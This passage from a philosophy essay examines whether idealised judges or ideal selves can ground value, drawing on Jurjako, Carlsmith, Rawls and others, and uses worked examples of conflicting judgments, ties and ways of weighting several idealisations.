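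Jurjako's other answer is that people may not think of reasons as independent. He cites surveys in which ordinary people's judgments did not clearly assume that morality is objective. Yifan Sun, one of his critics, thinks these surveys support neither side. Jurjako accepts that Sun may be right, but says a neutral result is enough for his purpose, because Enoch needs ordinary thinking to favour objectivity.

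Jurjako concludes that idealisation is justified because it lets a theory distinguish what seems to be a reason from what is one. This is a good reason to idealise in some way, but it doesn't favour any particular way. Even a theory that based the mother's reasons on what she would want after a bottle of wine would make this distinction, since her sober judgment could be mistaken.

Enoch's challenge does not apply to Rawls's competent judges, because Rawls used their verdicts only as evidence. A theorist who prefers Farid's calm verdict about the hospital bed to the verdict of Anna's weeping daughter can appeal to reliability, as the owner of the watch can, by saying that calm people are more likely to be correct.

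### The ideal self as an authority

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised related doubts about a view he had favoured, that a person's ideal self determines what is valuable for her. He thinks the view suffers from circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

Carlsmith first considers an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written the goal of making paperclips in one place in its software. They could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the goal had stayed the same. But they would not need to imagine an ideal Clippy to learn what it values, because they could just read the goal. People do not store their values in one place like this. They have desires, habits and principles, some of which conflict, and the idealisation is supposed to turn these into a definite set of values. We cannot require it to leave the person's values unchanged, because on this view it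 determines what they are.

An idealised self may have very strange values. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, which might take a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, and it admits it cannot explain the appeal to the actual Carlsmith. He could instead create a world of happy puppies, but the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. If the being is his ideal self, the view implies that it is right, but he cannot tell whether the process that produced it improved him or corrupted him.

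Suppose a novel turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her ideal self has read everything, it has read the novel and become an egoist. She may call that brainwashing, while people who have read the novel say it opened their eyes. A rule that persuasion is corrupt if it would work whatever its message would not exclude the novel, because the novel persuades people through its content. The rule also seems to condemn people's love of their home towns, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there.

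The altruist might ask her ideal self whether reading the novel counts as an improvement, but this is circular, because she must first know whether her ideal self has read it. An ideal self who has read it will probably approve, and one who has not may be relieved. Almost any process can pass this test, even brainwashing her into caring only about paperclips, since she would probably be grateful for it afterwards.

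Carlsmith uses "indeterminacy" to mean that a person may have no single ideal self. Two versions of her could learn the same facts in different orders and come to value different things. More information may not bring them to agree if facts alone don't determine what to want for its own sake. Her own opinion about how to idealise her may not help, since she may be torn about that too, or her answer may change with irrelevant things such as the weather.

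Passivity is easiest to see in the rule "Do whatever you would do if you were fully informed." Imagine a woman who has become fully informed and wants to know what to do. The rule tells her to do what a fully informed version of herself would do. She is that version, so she asks herself what she would do, and the answer is that she would try to follow the rule. She can get out of this loop only by making a decision. (Carlsmith allows that some versions of the view avoid the loop. A fully informed person might simply find herself wanting something.)

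Carlsmith concludes that people must partly choose what to value, instead of always trying to match a standard that already exists. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it. He can treat his possible selves as advisers and trust some more than others.

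### A standard for choosing the standard

Someone who wants to avoid choosing can look for a higher standard that picks out the right idealisation. This raises the "standards-for-standards" challenge, which Ben-Moshe discusses. If Smith's impartial spectator is the standard for moral judgments, we can ask why we should use that spectator and not another. A satisfactory answer seems to need a second, non-arbitrary standard, and we can then ask the same question about that one.

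The problem arises even for simple rules. Suppose a woman holds one judgment with a confidence of 0.9, and it conflicts with two others that she holds at 0.6 each, which are consistent with each other. If her rule is to drop the less confident judgment in any conflict, she keeps the first. If her rule is to keep the consistent set with the greatest total confidence, she keeps the other two, because 1.2 is more than 0.9. She might choose the rule that best fits the rest of her judgments. But to work out how well a rule fits them, she has to decide how to combine judgments of different strengths, which is what she wanted the rule for.

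Adding more careful checks does not end the regress, because for any process Carlsmith describes, he can describe a more thorough one that might have caught its mistakes. He considers defining his values as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step. He then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or have someone check the checkers.

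Everyone who reasons has to stop checking at some point, and this is usually harmless. A surveyor who has measured a field three times can stop if a fourth measurement is unlikely to be worth the time, because the field's area doesn't depend on how often she measures it. Someone who uses ideal judges only as evidence can stop for the same reason. But if a theory defines value by the last check, stopping after the third check instead of the fourth may change what is valuable, and saving time is a poor reason to change it.

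### How end points multiply

People do not have to become ideal for this problem to arise. It can appear when an ordinary person tries to make her judgments consistent. Suppose that a hospital manager holds three judgments about who should get a free bed:

- P: The bed should go to whoever arrived first (confidence 0.6).
- Q: The bed should go to the patient who would gain the most years of life (confidence 0.7).
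- R: A patient's age should make no difference (confidence 0.9).

P conflicts with Q because Anna arrived first but Ben would gain more years. Q conflicts with R because younger patients usually have more years to gain. P and R are compatible. Whenever the manager notices a conflict, she drops the judgment she is less sure of.

| Conflict she notices first | What she drops | What happens next | What remains |
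|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | P | She notices that Q conflicts with R and drops Q | R |
| Q and R | Q | Nothing, since P and R are compatible | P and R |

She gives Anna the bed in the second case but has no view in the first about which of them should get it, although she started with the same judgments and followed the same rule both times.

This difference is easy to remove. In the first case the manager dropped P only because of Q, and she has since given up Q, so she can readmit P. In longer chains of conflicts, she may also have to drop a weaker judgment when she readmits a stronger one. The simplest method is to start with the judgment she is surest of, work downwards, and keep each judgment that conflicts with nothing she has already kept. If no two judgments have the same confidence, the result doesn't depend on the order in which she noticed the conflicts.

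Ties are more difficult. Suppose the manager is equally sure that hospitals must treat the sickest patients first and that they must save as many lives as possible. In an epidemic she cannot always do both. Dropping either judgment makes her views consistent, so she has two possible end points. Readmitting the dropped judgment does not help, because it conflicts with the one she kept. Ten separate ties would give her 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible end points. She could ensure a single result by dropping both judgments in every tie, but then she would have no answer to some of the most important questions.

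The method also assumes that her confidence in each judgment stays fixed while she reflects. But the order in which philosophers read the cases affected their judgments about diverting a boxcar, so her confidence in Q may depend on whether she thought about Anna or Ben first. If so, the order can affect the result even without a tie.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asked whether there is only one reflective equilibrium but did not try to answer the question. He assumed that people who reached reflective equilibrium would hold roughly the same principles or divide along a few main lines, such as utilitarianism and its traditional rivals. He added that a single person might feel torn between opposing views.

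Scanlon's advice to retrace the steps that led to different conclusions works well for two managers who both started with P, Q and R. The one who kept only R can see that she gave up P for the sake of a judgment she no longer holds. The advice works less well for a tie, because the managers will find where they diverged but may find no reason to prefer either choice.

What the two managers should conclude depends on how they use the end points. If the end points are evidence, at most one of the conflicting judgments about epidemics is correct, and reflection has not shown which, so both managers should be less confident. If the end points define what is right, treating the sickest first is right according to one of them and wrong according to the other. A relativist can accept that what is right for one person or society may be wrong for another, but this does not help the manager who faces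 the tie by herself, because both end points are hers.

### Improving people by their own standards

One way to choose an idealisation is to use each person's own view of what would improve her. Yudkowsky did this when he let Fred's wish to be free of hatred count against Fred's plan to kill Steve. Sobel mentions Connie Rosati's similar proposal to use the desires a person would have under conditions she accepts as authoritative, at least when sober and aware. Her ideal self is then less likely to seem like an outside authority, since she helped choose it.

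But a person's standards can be worse than their desires. A prison guard under a brutal regime might pity the prisoners and sometimes give them bread, but be ashamed of this and wish he were harder. If we improved him by his own standards, he would lose his pity and stop giving them bread. Carlsmith asks why a wish about one's own desires should override them, when the desires belong to the person just as much as the wish does.

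The guard may not wish to be harder if he understood more, but appealing to that wish means improving his standards before we use them to improve him, and someone has to choose how. The same difficulty arises if his standards tell him to avoid information. If he believes that a loyal citizen never reads foreign newspapers, a version of him improved by his own standards would never learn what the regime has done.

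### Idealising as little as possible

A more cautious approach is to correct only plain mistakes. The woman with the glass of petrol wants gin, and we need only tell her what is in the glass. Regan Reitsma, another of Jurjako's critics, thinks her case needs no idealisation, because she has a basic desire for gin and petrol will not satisfy it, so she has no good reason to drink it. He warns that more reflection might do harm. If she thought about how dishonest bartenders can be, she might become too frightened to enjoy a bar again, and it is hard to see why this frightened version of her should decide what she has reason to do.

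Jurjako replies that Reitsma has idealised after all, because asking what it is advisable for her to do means asking what a better-informed adviser would tell her. He thinks an adviser can take her actual desires into account without going through the frightening thoughts. He also sees no reason to treat some desires as beyond revision, since people also care about their ideals, which may lead them to change their other desires.

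Small corrections are easy to defend because almost everyone welcomes them, but they are less useful for the problem that led philosophers to idealise moral judges. A slaveholder may be wrong about very few of the facts that bear on how to get what he wants. If we correct only those errors, he will run his plantation more efficiently. For him to judge slavery wrong, we probably have to give him sympathy or impartiality too, and those are not small corrections to his aims.

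Another version allows large changes but makes them in small steps, each of which the person approves before taking it. She never has to trust someone very different from herself, because each new self differs only slightly from the one that approved it. But many small steps can still turn her into someone the original person would have hated to become. The early steps may matter most. If the mother first becomes a little less attached to her daughter, she may find it easier to approve of becoming less attached still.

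### Looking for agreement

If many different idealisations give the same verdict, it may not matter which one we choose. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats. So he could be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake, even if those selves disagree about what he should do instead.

This approach is better at ruling acts out than at settling disputes, because the mother's three judges might all forbid her to burn the money and still disagree about the vaccines. Complete agreement also becomes less likely as we consult more judges. If each of 20 judges independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving an act, the chance that all 20 approve is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

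The strongest objection is that the verdict depends on which idealisations we include. Some possible processes would turn Carlsmith into someone who wants to eat bricks. If they count, his ideal selves disagree about eating bricks. If he excludes them as brainwashing, he needs to know how brainwashing differs from improvement, and the altruist who was afraid of the novel could not find a rule for telling them apart. He can instead exclude them because of the desire they produce, but then he is relying on his present judgment that eating bricks is worthless.

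### Dividing the weight

We could give each idealisation a share of the influence instead of requiring them all to agree. The mother might give a third each to the detached observer, the informed parent and the person she wishes to be. If the observer chose the vaccines and the other two chose the lessons, she could spend a third of the money on vaccines and the rest on lessons, or spend it all on lessons because two of the three chose them. Either way, she would consider all three and avoid treating one disputed idealisation as certainly correct.

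The shares depend on how we count the judges. Suppose the mother wishes only to be better informed, so the informed parent and the person she wishes to be are nearly the same. If she counts them as one judge, the lessons get half the weight instead of two thirds. A philosopher who favoured the vaccines could increase their share by describing three slightly different detached observers. To prevent this, we need a rule for when two idealisations are really different and a reason for giving them equal weight. We would have to defend those choices in turn, so dividing the weight does not end the regress.

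Judges may also differ in how strongly they feel, which makes it hard to combine their preferences fairly. If we add the preferences up, a judge who cares a hundred times more than the others will win almost every time. If we instead give every judge the same influence, a mild preference can outweigh a desperate one. We cannot use the judges' own opinions to settle which method is fair without first deciding how to combine those opinions.

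### Accepting a choice

The remaining option, Carlsmith's, is to admit that facts and procedures will not fully determine our choice. Its advantage is honesty, since the other proposals also require a choice, even if only about which idealisations to count.

The main difficulty with this view is that it may remove the possibility of error. One attraction of an ideal self was that a person could want something, or sincerely believe it valuable, and still be mistaken. But if Carlsmith's friend may reject his ideal self because it resembles Voldemort, a cruel man may reject his own because it is kind. Carlsmith would say that the man has created his values rather than discovered them, and he accepts that such a choice is in a sense infallible. He hopes to explain how it differs from an arbitrary pick, such as taking one of two identical tins from a shelf, but admits that he has not worked this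 out. At least one difference is that the person choosing his values does not feel indifferent between the options.

A chosen idealisation also has little authority over anyone who did not choose it. Carlsmith's account concerns what is valuable for a particular person. But slaves have a complaint against a slaveholder whatever he has chosen to value, and we usually want a moral theory to explain why.

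People can still give reasons for preferring one idealisation to another, even if those reasons do not single one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ideal observers and Rawls's original position as justificatory devices, which a person can consider alongside principles and arguments in wide reflective equilibrium. If a device fits her judgments, it may give her a powerful new argument for the principles it supports. She may be surer that a fair judge must be impartial than of any particular principle. If the device leads to a verdict she cannot accept, she has a reason to change the device or her judgment.

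This procedure can explain why an observer who knows the facts is better than one who is drunk, but it does not guarantee that everyone will arrive at the same observer, because reflective equilibrium may have several end points. It also takes away most of the observer's special authority. The mother might trust a detached observer about how much the vaccines matter, but not about whether she may love her daughter more than a stranger. She would then weigh the observer's advice against her existing convictions, as she would a sensible friend's.
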